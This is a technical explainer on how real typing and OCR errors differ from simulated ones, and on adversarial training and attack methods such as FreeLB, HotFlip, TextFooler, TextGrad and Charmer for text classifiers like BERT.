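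It is harder to establish how common each of these errors is than to list them. In MulTypo, the typo generator that Zhao and colleagues built, wrong keys, missing letters and swaps each make up 28.25% of typos, and extra letters make up 15.25%. The split reflects an earlier study of keystroke logs, which found extra letters less common than the other three. The program never changes the first letter of a word, where errors are rare, and it counts only the keys immediately to the left and right as neighbours. These settings are reasonable, but the equal split among the first three types was chosen for convenience rather than measured.

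Edit histories are one source of real errors, because they keep the text from before and after each correction. Zhao and colleagues added errors from a collection based on Wikipedia's edit history to their comparison of MulTypo with random edits. They tested one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters in English, German, French and Hindi. The table gives the model's scores on school mathematics and reading comprehension.

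| Task and share of words hit | Random edits | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics, 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics, 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Reading, 10% | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| Reading, 40% | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Reading, 70% | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |

In mathematics, random edits did the most damage at every rate, though with 70% of words hit, real Wikipedia errors did almost as much. Across all five tasks, MulTypo was the mildest of the three in 12 of 15 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe its effects as generally lying between those of random edits and Wikipedia errors, and take the results as support for its realism. MulTypo could be gentler than real typing, or the Wikipedia collection could be flawed, since it includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, which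 aren't typos. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Korean and Japanese keyboards

The best measured shares of each error type come from Korean. Written Korean groups its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, but people type one jamo at a time, so a slip can change the inside of a block. If 감기 (a cold) loses the final consonant of its first block, it becomes 가기 (going), which is also a valid word. Other slips leave a stray jamo outside any block.

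Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, defined five types of error, which can overlap, and checked them against a Korean corpus of 729,755 annotated errors from real keyboard and voice input. The five types covered 96.2% of all the errors and 99.1% of the keyboard errors.

They then added each type of error to 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean examinations, changing between 5% and 25% of the syllables and leaving the answer options intact. The table shows the real frequency of each error and the accuracy of one of their models, EXAONE with 7.8 billion parameters, averaged over the error rates. The model's accuracy on clean questions was 47.2%.

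| Type of error | Share of real keyboard errors | Accuracy with this error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| Wrong jamo (neighbouring key) | 39.5% | 43.7% |
| Missing final consonant | 19.6% | 43.3% |
| Repeated jamo | 12.9% | 45.3% |
| Swapped jamo | 3.9% | 41.4% |

Missing spaces, the most common error, did almost no harm, while swapped jamo, the rarest, did the most. A search for damaging changes would therefore favour swapped jamo, although they account for only about one keyboard error in 25. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because Lee and Lee counted missing spaces as a share of all spaces and the other errors as a share of all syllables, and a sentence has many more syllables than spaces. They suggest that the tokenizer partly restores word boundaries when a space is missing.

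At the highest error rate, accuracy fell by up to 10.0 points for this model and 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, also lost more accuracy from jamo errors than from missing spaces. The corpus check shows that the list of error types is nearly complete. But the test used the same range of error rates for every type, so its average losses don't estimate how much accuracy models would lose on real Korean typing.

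Most people type Japanese by entering the sound of a word in Latin letters, which a program called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. For example, "sanka" can become 参加 (participation). If the typist swaps the last two letters and enters "sanak", the editor can produce 三亜k, which is meaningless. The swap changes the whole word, and a confusion matrix of the visible characters would not record it. The editor can also produce the wrong word when every keystroke is correct, because 酸化 (oxidation) is also typed "sanka".

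Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. They simulated typing slips in Latin letters and then converted the text to Japanese, as an input method editor (IME) would. Average accuracy was 60.9% on clean questions, 56.2% with swapped keys and 54.2% with wrong keys. It barely changed when a word was replaced by another with the same sound (60.5%), when an English word was typed with the IME switched on (60.9%) or when letters and digits were double-width (61.0%).

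The last three results may look better than they should, because many questions may have come through unchanged or nearly so. Those errors could occur only where a question contained a listed word, Latin letters or digits. The wrong-key errors are also less realistic than their name suggests. The program ignored the keyboard layout and replaced a vowel with any other vowel and a consonant with any other consonant. It also picked the keys to swap at random, whereas typists mostly swap neighbouring letters. Mibayashi and Ohshima know of collections of real Japanese typos, taken from the edit histories of Wikipedia and GitHub, but didn't use them to set how often each error occurs.

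### OCR errors

OCR engines confuse characters that look alike. In many typefaces, the lower-case letter l is hard to tell from the digit 1, and an r followed by an n looks like an m, so an engine may read "modern" as "modem". Nguyen and Zang report that EasyOCR, one of the engines in the receipt experiments, reads "by" as "bv". A typist would rarely make this mistake, because y and v are far apart on an English keyboard. Typists instead confuse letters whose keys are adjacent, such as o and p, even when the letters look different.

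Counting errors one character at a time also misrepresents the "modem" error. The engine made one mistake, reading "rn" as "m", but the alignment records two, an r that became an m and an n that disappeared. A program that draws errors from the resulting matrix would sometimes turn a lone r into an m or drop an n from "dinner", which the engine may never do.

OCR engines also misplace the boundaries between words. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens for training language models, much of it from old books, newspapers and government documents. The digitised parts contained so many errors that the researchers trained a model to correct them, including words that the OCR had wrongly split or merged. When a space is missing, a tokenizer like BERT's has to split one long string.

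*OCR-EDR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) sorts the errors of recent document-reading systems into five classes. In two of them the whole output is wrong, because it is unusable or doesn't match the page. The other three are missing or extra content, wrong characters, and faulty structure such as a wrong reading order. A confusion matrix handles wrong characters well and the other classes poorly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also warn that comparing strings can count errors the system didn't make, because two different codes for a mathematical symbol can print identically on the page.

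Errors in reading handwriting can run over several characters. Xu and colleagues give the example of 乌龟默默想着, which the engine read as 乌乌黑黑的箱子. Google Translate renders the original as "The tortoise meditated" and the engine's output as "Jet black box". They suggest that once the engine had misread the second character as 乌, it read the following 默 as 黑, which forms part of 默, because 乌黑 is a word meaning jet black. The engine read only the first character correctly, and the alignment has six edits for six original characters, a character error rate of 100%.

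A confusion matrix would be extremely unlikely to produce this output, because it would have to make all six errors independently. The engine instead made one error that raised the probability of the others. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to imitate such runs of errors, alongside simpler simulators that change one token at a time.

### When a vision-language model reads the page

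People increasingly use vision-language models, which take an image as input and write text, instead of conventional OCR engines. These models generate each piece of text from the image and from what they have already written. Where the image is unclear, they tend to write a word that fits the context. Nguyen and Zang give the example of "has" for "had".

They measured how often a wrong letter produces a real word by running four general vision-language models, one model specialised in documents and two conventional OCR engines on 229,395 lines of print, handwriting and photographed signs in 16 languages. They counted a word as real if it occurred at least twice in the correct transcripts for that language. To estimate the chance rate, they damaged the same words 20 times with the same number of edits, using letters drawn at random according to their frequency in the language. The table shows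 the percentage of letter errors that formed a real word, with the chance rate in brackets.

| Text | General vision-language models | Conventional engines |
|---|---|---|
| English, printed | 14 (5) | 18 (22) |
| English, signs | 22 (12) | 24 (20) |
| German, printed | 30 (3) | 4 (5) |
| German, handwritten | 45 (4) | 5 (5) |
| French, printed | 30 (4) | 7 (9) |
| Spanish, printed | 29 (2) | 11 (10) |
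| Vietnamese, printed | 87 (18) | 25 (20) |

The vision-language models' errors formed real words far more often than chance in every language and type of text that Nguyen and Zang could test, except Hindi signs. In English handwriting, 57% of their errors formed real words, against 14% expected by chance, but the conventional engines provided too few errors there to compare. The conventional engines' rates stayed within 10 percentage points of chance throughout, so their errors resemble random ones on this measure, even though the letters they confuse are not random. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of system is weakest in English print, where the conventional engines' errors formed real words slightly more often than the vision-language models' errors did. The chance rates for the two differ because they made errors in different words.

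When an error produces a non-word such as "bv", a tokenizer will probably split it into pieces or treat it as something rare. If the error instead produces a common word with its own token, such as "has", the model receives an ordinary sentence with a different meaning, and a spelling checker won't flag it. Training a model to tolerate odd token sequences would do little for this second kind of error, because the sequence isn't odd.

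### Equal error rates, unequal damage

Character error rate doesn't measure any of these differences. Nguyen and Zang compare two errors that each change one letter. Writing "strategicallv" for "strategically" doesn't hinder the reader, but when an engine turns the agency acronym "AGFD" into "ACFD", the reader can't tell that the name is wrong. Even the same substitution can have different effects. In a Vietnamese example, changing one accented letter turns the word for "being" into the word for "worthy", which readers could correct from the sentence. The same change turns Tấm, the heroine of a folk tale, into Tám, another name, and readers could not recover the original.

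Their alternative, semCER, keeps the alignment but gives each edit a severity between 0 and 1. It divides the sum of these severities, instead of the number of edits, by the number of characters in the text. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rates how hard each edit would be for a reader to notice and repair, on five levels worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The severity is the average of these values, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each level. One line in the study had six edits in 35 characters, a character error rate of 17.1%. The severities added up to 1.90, so its semCER was 5.4%.

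To check the model's severity ratings, Nguyen and Zang asked three to five readers per language to judge errors. On single edits, the model's ratings correlated with the readers' at 0.81 in English, 0.66 in Vietnamese and 0.82 in Chinese. Nguyen and Zang also collected pairs of transcripts that the two measures ranked in opposite orders. Readers agreed with semCER on 71% of the English pairs, 79% of the Vietnamese and 78% of the Chinese. A character error rate that ignores spaces, punctuation and capitals did about as well in Vietnamese (80%) but worse in English (58%) and Chinese (60%). On whole transcripts, this simpler rate matched readers' judgements at least as well as semCER, and Nguyen and Zang still recommend it for scoring them.

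The severity of an error depends more on the language than on the engine. The average severity of an edit was 0.26 in English and 0.74 in Telugu, where a wrong vowel sign usually makes a different word. On lines where a vision-language model and EasyOCR made the same number of errors, the vision-language model's errors were more severe in Chinese and Vietnamese and mostly slightly less severe in English, French and Spanish. The English differences were about 0.01, and 8 of the 24 comparisons were statistically significant. The fluent errors of vision-language models are therefore not always worse overall. However, their wrong letters were rated more severe than those of conventional engines in every language tested except Spanish, partly because the rating scale gives higher scores to errors that form valid words.

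These severities describe damage to a human reader, and Nguyen and Zang did not test whether they predict damage to a model. The order could well be different for a classifier like BERT. A person can easily read "strategicallv" as "strategically", but the wrong last letter can change how the tokenizer splits the word. "Has" for "had" may mislead a person about when something happened, but it would rarely change whether a film review counts as positive.

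## How does adversarial training search for weak spots in a text model?

Adversarial training ranks errors by how much they raise the model's loss, whereas a confusion matrix ranks them by how often they happen. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

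### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training texts small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each text with the highest loss among the changed versions in its allowed set:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a text, y its label, S(x) the set of allowed versions of x, f_θ the model and L the loss. If a review has three allowed versions with losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.3, only the 2.3 counts, no matter how rarely people would type that version. The worst-case risk is the average of these maximum losses over all texts.

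Training alternates between the two parts of the formula. The inner search holds the parameters fixed and looks for a changed input with a high loss. The outer step then holds that input fixed and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Neither step is guaranteed to find the best solution, because a neural network's loss has many peaks and valleys. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, credit Madry and colleagues, who worked on images, with showing that the procedure still works reliably in practice if the inner search takes several small steps.

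### From the gradient to a harmful change

The search usually can't try every possible change, so it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each number in the input, this gradient measures how fast the loss rises as that number grows. During training, the backward pass that computes gradients for the parameters can also compute the input gradient with little extra computation.

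For a small change δ to the input, the first-order expansion of the loss is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

where g is the gradient. Suppose no input number may change by more than a limit ε. Each product gᵢδᵢ can then reach its maximum independently of the others, with δᵢ = +ε where the gradient is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. This is the gradient-sign method, and the predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.

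With a gradient of (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.01, the change is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01). The predicted rise in loss is 0.003 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.006.

The best change depends on what ε limits. If ε limits the length of δ, the best change points along the gradient, which here gives about (0.008, −0.005, 0.003). If ε limits the sum of the absolute changes, the whole change goes into the number with the largest gradient, giving (0.01, 0, 0). Cohen and colleagues compared all three versions and chose the gradient-sign one for their own training.

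The expansion is accurate only near the original input, so a single long step can overshoot. If the changed input doesn't have a higher loss than the clean one, Cohen and colleagues divide ε by ten and try again.

Projected search is the more common remedy. It takes a short step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again. Whenever the total change leaves the allowed region, a projection moves it back to the nearest point inside. With a length limit of 0.01, for example, a change of (0.009, −0.012, 0) has length 0.015, so the projection shrinks it by a third to (0.006, −0.008, 0). Each step requires one run forwards through the model and one backwards, so training with a ten-step search takes roughly ten times as much computation.

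### Letters can't change by a small amount

All of this assumes that the input is made of numbers that can change slightly. A model that reads letters represents each one as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the letter's own place and 0 everywhere else. In a 26-letter alphabet, b has its 1 in the second place. Adding 0.01 in the third place, which belongs to c, produces a vector that doesn't represent any letter. The only valid alternatives to b are the other letters, and changing b to any of them means moving the 1 to a different place.

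The developer therefore has to choose between training in embedding space and searching among real texts. Embedding-space training can still use the mathematics above, but it produces inputs that correspond to no text. A search among real texts considers only candidates that a person could write, but the gradient is at best a rough guide.

### Small changes to the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied embedding-space training to a recurrent network. For each text, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole sequence of word embeddings, scaled it to length ε and added it to the embeddings. They then trained the network on the sum of the losses for the clean and changed versions. Because a change of length ε would hardly matter if the network learned very large embeddings, they rescaled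 the embeddings to a fixed spread.

"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" states that its method is not intended as a defence. An attacker can't submit a changed word embedding, since it matches no word, so the paper uses the training only to keep the classifier from overfitting.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that needs no labels, so the model can also learn from unlabelled texts, such as the 50,000 extra reviews that come with IMDB. The search looks for the small change that moves the model's output probabilities furthest from those for the clean input, and training penalises the difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so its gradient at the clean input is also zero and gives the search no direction.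 The search therefore starts from a tiny random change, takes the gradient there and scales it to length ε.

FreeLB applies the idea to BERT and RoBERTa during fine-tuning. With three search steps, it handles each batch of texts as follows.

1. Draw a small random change and add it to the token embeddings. The vectors for a token's position and for which of two joined texts it belongs to stay as they are.
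2. Run the model and, in one backward pass, compute the gradients for the parameters and for the change.
3. Add a third of the parameter gradient to a running total, without updating the model yet.
4. Move the change a fixed distance along its own gradient, and shrink it if it is now longer than ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 twice more.
6. Update the parameters once, using the total.

FreeLB uses the parameter gradients from the intermediate steps of its search, which ordinary projected search throws away. In a three-step search, the model learns equally from the random starting point, the point after one move and the point after two. The third move has no effect on training because the parameter update comes straight after it. FreeLB therefore minimises the average loss over increasingly harmful versions of the input, rather than the highest loss the search finds. The name stands for "free large-batch",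 because the effect resembles training on a batch three times as large.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on clean text rather than security. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of the smaller BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. They note that adversarial training of image models, by contrast, can lower accuracy on clean pictures by 10 to 15%.

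They also argue that changing embeddings is strictly stronger than changing text, because the search can reach points that no text produces. The search can move in more directions, but a respelling can move the embeddings further than the search is allowed to go.

SMART, a 2019 method by Jiang and colleagues, also searches for small changes to the embeddings. Like virtual adversarial training, it penalises the resulting change in the model's output. The gains on clean text don't appear in every setting. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 200 examples each, one for SQuAD and one for answering questions about tweets. On SQuAD, plain fine-tuning reached an exact match of 58.9% on clean text, compared with 57.0% for FreeLB and 52.6% for SMART. On the tweets, FreeLB reached an F1 of 76.6, compared with 68.1 for plain fine-tuning and 66.7 for SMART.

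### Why random noise raises the loss less

Adding random numbers to the embeddings takes less computation than searching, but it changes the loss much less. To first order, a change of a given length affects the loss in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient. This cosine is 1 for a change along the gradient, while for a random direction in d dimensions it averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d.

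A random change to a 768-dimensional BERT embedding typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with the gradient, in absolute value. It therefore moves the loss roughly 4% as much as a gradient step of the same length, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. For a 20-token sentence, which has 15,360 embedding values, the typical cosine falls to 0.008.

Miyato and colleagues compared their adversarial changes with random ones of controlled size on IMDB. Every adversarial version beat every random one. The best adversarial version had an error rate of 5.91%, compared with 7.39% for the same network without either kind of change.

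The argument applies only to small changes spread over many numbers. A random typo replaces one or more tokens with others, so the change is neither small nor spread out, and a single wrong keystroke can raise BERT's loss a great deal. The weakness of random noise in the embeddings is therefore not evidence that training on random or simulated typos is weak.

### Searching over real texts

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to estimate how much replacing one letter with another would raise the loss. Its classifier reads characters directly, so each letter in the text is a one-hot vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. Replacing "a" with "b" subtracts 1 from the vector's "a" entry and adds 1 to its "b" entry. To first order, the predicted rise in loss is the gradient at the "b" entry minus the gradient at the "a" entry.

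One backward pass thus estimates the effect of every possible substitution in the text. For a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 70, that is 6,900 substitutions, each of which would otherwise need its own run of the model. HotFlip treats an insertion as a substitution followed by a shift of all the later letters in the word, and a deletion as the reverse. To combine several changes, it keeps the ten most promising combinations at each step and extends them.

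In one HotFlip example, a classifier labels a news item about Soweto as world news. When the d in "mood" is changed to a capital P, it labels the item as science and technology with 95% confidence. P and d look different and are far apart on the keyboard, so typists and OCR engines would rarely make this error. HotFlip also rejects any change that produces a word in the vocabulary, to avoid altering the meaning, so it excludes errors like "has" for "had".

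Ebrahimi and colleagues trained with a faster, weaker search that substitutes 20% of the characters at once after a single backward pass. They left out insertions and deletions, which take many times longer to generate. They then attacked each model with the full search, limited to substitutions.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
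| Random character changes, chosen without gradients | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Gradient-based changes to character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip substitutions | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real substitutions worked better than training on changed embeddings, at least against an attack of the same kind. Random character changes barely helped against this attack. However, the attacker had access to the gradient, unlike a person making typing errors, and the experiment didn't include ordinary typing errors.

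BERT has no vector for each letter, so HotFlip's estimate doesn't transfer directly to character edits in BERT. Cohen and colleagues address this with a method called SDBN-h. It picks one of seven types of edit at random, such as deleting a letter, doubling one or replacing one with a Cyrillic lookalike, and tries it separately at each position in the text. It then measures how far each edit moves the embeddings along the gradient of the clean text, and trains on the version that moves them furthest.

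SDBN-h's search needs only one backward pass, but it relies on the first-order expansion, which may be inaccurate for changes this large. Cohen and colleagues observe that edits which break up a token move the embeddings far from the original, so the edit that SDBN-h picks may not be the most harmful one. The seven types of edit are also equally likely, whatever their share of real typing errors, and they don't include replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

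#### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs no gradient and uses only the probabilities that the model returns. It first ranks the words of a text, scoring each by how far the probability of the right label falls when that word is deleted. If the deletion changes the model's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of the new label to the word's score. It then drops function words such as "the" from the ranking.

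TextFooler starts with the highest-ranked word and collects up to 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors designed for that purpose. It keeps those with the same part of speech, then uses a separate model to discard any that change the sentence's meaning too much. It tries each remaining candidate in the sentence. If any of them change the attacked model's answer, it picks the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the right label and moves on to the next word.

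TextFooler flipped a classifier's verdict on one review by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". On short film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about 17% of the words. When Jin and colleagues chose which words to replace at random, accuracy was still 68.3%, so much of the drop depends on how TextFooler ranks the words. TextFooler only replaces words with other words, so it doesn't try misspellings.

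#### TextGrad

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) also replaces words, but it uses the gradient and the projection again. For each position, a language model like BERT proposes replacements that fit the sentence. The search gives each position a probability of being changed and each replacement a probability of being chosen. Unlike letters, these probabilities can change by small amounts.

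At each step, TextGrad draws 20 texts according to the probabilities, averages the gradients of the loss over them and uses the average to adjust the probabilities. The projection then keeps each probability between 0 and 1 and limits the expected number of changes to a quarter of the number of words. After the last step, TextGrad draws texts once more and keeps the most fluent one that fools the model.

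TextGrad removes word fragments and antonyms from its replacement list, and it doesn't insert or delete words. It also penalises replacements that the language model finds unlikely in the sentence. This penalty is the closest any of these searches comes to using a probability, but it measures how natural a word is in the sentence, whereas a channel distribution measures how likely someone is to produce the word by mistake. The two measures can disagree, since "teh" is a common slip for "the" but unnatural in almost any sentence.

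Replacing words can also change what a text means, and training on the changed text with its original label then teaches the model something false. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, cite the TextGrad paper's finding that 56.5% of its adversarial texts changed the meaning of the sentence. Character edits seem less likely to change the meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to classify news items, their median accuracy was 87.5% on clean items and 85.7% on items that HotFlip had altered.

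#### Charmer

Abad Rocamora and colleagues propose Charmer, which allows any text within a given Levenshtein distance of the original. To list the possible edits, Charmer places an empty slot before, between and after the letters, so "dog" becomes seven slots, three of them filled. Putting a letter into an empty slot is an insertion, changing the letter in a filled slot is a substitution, and removing it is a deletion.

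The set of possible texts grows very quickly with the number of edits. For a sentence of 100 characters and an alphabet of 70, one edit gives up to 201 × 71 = 14,271 texts, and two edits give up to about 200 million. Charmer therefore searches in two stages.

To find the positions that matter, the search puts a space into each slot in turn, measures the loss and keeps the 20 slots where the loss was highest. It then tries every character, and the empty symbol, in each of those slots. With an alphabet of 70, that makes 1,420 candidates. The search keeps the candidate with the highest loss and stops if the model now answers wrongly. Otherwise, it ranks the positions again for the new text and makes another edit, up to 10 edits for most tasks. The search is greedy and never undoes an edit, so it can miss a pair of edits that do harm only together.

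Inside training, Charmer makes a single edit per text, so the model never trains on a swap of neighbouring letters, which counts as two.

### Searching afresh or adding a fixed batch

FreeLB, HotFlip, TextGrad and Charmer repeat the search throughout training, as the objective requires. Jin and colleagues instead ran TextFooler once on the training texts, added the adversarial texts that had fooled BERT to the training data, and retrained BERT on the enlarged set.

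A fixed batch of adversarial examples captures the weak spots of the model before retraining. Suppose that model fails when "fully" replaces "totally". The retrained model learns that case, but a fresh search may find that "entirely" now causes an error. Retraining brought only small gains when Jin and colleagues attacked the retrained BERT. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews, and from 4.0% to 8.3% on sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The attack also had to change more words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on the film reviews. HotFlip's fresh search reduced the attack success rate by almost 29 percentage points, but it used a different model, task and attack, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much fresh search helps.

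The main argument for a fixed batch is that it takes less computation. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 166 times for each short film review. Doing this for all 9,000 training reviews would take about 1.5 million queries per epoch, whereas FreeLB needs three forward and backward passes per text.

Cohen and colleagues' SDBN-p is a compromise for models that generate text. Before training, a large language model writes several altered versions of each training text, including some with typos. In every pass through the data, the method computes the model's loss on each version and trains on the one with the highest loss. The pool of versions stays fixed, but the version chosen can change as the model changes.

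The table compares the changes each method allows during training. None of the methods that allow character edits gives more weight to the common ones.

| Method | What the allowed set contains | Character edits | Error frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues, virtual adversarial training, SMART | Small changes to the embeddings | Only if a respelling's embeddings lie within the limit | No |
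| FreeLB | Small changes to the token embeddings, up to a total length | Only if a respelling's embeddings lie within the limit | No |
| HotFlip | Texts with up to 20% of characters substituted | Substitutions only | No |
| SDBN-h | Texts with one edit of a randomly drawn type, alongside small changes to the embeddings | Yes, of seven types | No, each type is equally likely |
| SDBN-p | A few versions of each text written by a language model | Some | No |
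| TextFooler | Texts with important words replaced by near-synonyms | No | No |
| TextGrad | Texts with words replaced by others that fit the sentence | No | No, only how natural a word is |
| Charmer | Texts with one character inserted, deleted or substituted | Yes, except swaps | No |

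## Does a typo fall inside the region that embedding-space training covers?

FreeLB and similar methods train a model on points near the embeddings of a clean text. These methods prepare the model directly for a misspelling only if the embeddings of the misspelled text lie among those points. That depends on how the tokenizer splits the misspelling and on how far apart the embeddings of different tokens are.

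### One wrong letter, several tokens

Cohen and colleagues give three examples of typos that break a word with its own token into pieces.

| Word | Typo | Tokens after the typo | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| reactivate | reactviate (letters swapped) | react, via, te | 1 becomes 3 |
| card | crd (letter missing) | c, rd | 1 becomes 2 |
| would | woudd (wrong letter) | wo, ud, d | 1 becomes 3 |

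*From Tokens to Words* (2024), a study of how large language models represent words internally, reports similar splits for random errors. The researchers misspelled words of more than four letters that had their own token, which split each word into two to five tokens. "Development" without its p became "de", "vel", "oment". With an added f it became "dev", "elf", "op", "ment", where "elf" is an ordinary English word unrelated to development.

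Misspellings usually split into several tokens because a vocabulary consists mostly of frequent strings, and few misspellings are frequent. But Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that a vocabulary learned from web text with many instances of "teh" is more likely to contain it as a single token than one learned from carefully edited text. The most common typos may therefore leave a word's token count unchanged, as may errors that produce another common word, such as "dig" for "dog".

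Zhu and colleagues counted the new tokens that each kind of change added across a whole prompt, relative to the length of the clean prompt. With the tokenizers of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.5, wrong-key errors added two to three times as many as filler text of the same severity. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that ordering errors lengthened prompts slightly more than the other typing errors it tested. This matters for real typing because swapped letters are among the most common slips.

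### Why a longer list is out of reach

BERT-base represents a text of n tokens as n vectors of 768 numbers, which form a table with n rows. The adversarial search adds a second table of the same shape, filled with small numbers, so the sum still has n rows. If a typo splits the token "card" into "c" and "rd", the misspelled text has n + 1 rows. Adding numbers of any size can't change the number of rows, so the typo lies outside the region at any radius.

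Software usually pads short texts with empty positions so that all texts in a batch have the same length. This can give the clean and misspelled texts' embedding tables the same number of rows, but it doesn't bring the typo inside the region that training covers. If "I lost my card today" becomes "I lost my crd today", the fourth row has "card" in one table and "c" in the other, the fifth has "today" and "rd", and the sixth has padding and "today". From the typo onward, every row pairs two unrelated tokens. The model also ignores padding, so changing the clean text's padding row during the search would not affect the answer.

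The same misalignment affects SDBN-h, which scores each character edit by how far the edit moves the embeddings along the gradient. If it compares the embeddings row by row, an edit near the start of a sentence shifts more rows than one near the end, so the edit's score partly reflects the shift rather than the misspelling.

### Distances when the token count stays the same

The radius matters for typos that don't change the number of tokens. Cohen and colleagues' plain embedding-space method, SDBN, may change each of the 768 numbers in a token's embedding by at most 0.0001, so it can move the embedding a distance of at most 0.0001 × √768, or about 0.0028.

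Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. SDBN limits the same quantity, so these distances can be compared with its limit. The closest pair of tokens is 0.030 apart, 300 times SDBN's limit. The median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106, about a thousand times the limit, and the middle 80% of distances lie between 0.072 and 0.134.

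Any typo that leaves the token count unchanged replaces at least one token with another, so in BERT-tiny it changes at least one embedding coordinate by 0.030 or more. Embedding scales differ between models, so the distances in BERT-base and DeBERTa may be different, but their tokens would have to be hundreds of times closer together than BERT-tiny's for SDBN's region to contain a second token.

A misspelling probably lies further from the original word than the nearest neighbour does, because neighbours in embedding space tend to resemble each other in meaning more than in spelling. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) lists the tokens closest to "ashamed" in a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews as "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid". A region that grew outwards from "ashamed" would reach "embarrassed"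 long before the fragments of a misspelling. Conti, Astruc and colleagues also replaced tokens with their nearest neighbours and measured how far the embeddings moved. Punctuation marks and numbers moved least, and rare words moved further than common ones. BERT is harmed most by misspellings of the informative words in a review, which are often among the rarer ones, so the region is least likely to contain substitutes for the words that most need them.

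A search can also be checked by turning its output back into text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, replaced each adversarially changed embedding with the nearest token in the vocabulary and got the original tokens back, so the model had trained on altered embeddings of the same words.

Some researchers set much larger limits than Cohen and colleagues. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes adversarial training of GPT-2 in which each token's embedding can move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. For a token whose embedding has average length, a 10% limit covers only vectors within about 6 degrees of the original (a cosine similarity of at least 0.995), so another token's embedding would have to point in almost the same direction to fall inside it.

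### Why not make the region larger?

Cohen and colleagues tried limits from 0.00001 to 10 on BERT-base, with 1,000 training examples from Banking77, a set of customer questions that the model sorts into 77 types. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's own parameters fixed. Without adversarial training, the fine-tuned model was 66.4% accurate on clean text.

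| Largest change to any coordinate | Accuracy on clean text |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 67.4% |
| 0.0001 | 72.9% |
| 0.001 | 63.0% |
| 0.01 | 4.4% |

At a limit of 0.01, still only a third of the distance between the closest tokens in BERT-tiny, the model learns almost nothing, probably because the limit applies to every token at once. A typo changes one or two tokens a lot and leaves the others alone, but a limit large enough to allow that change in one token allows an equally large change in every token of the sentence, and the search uses the full allowance.

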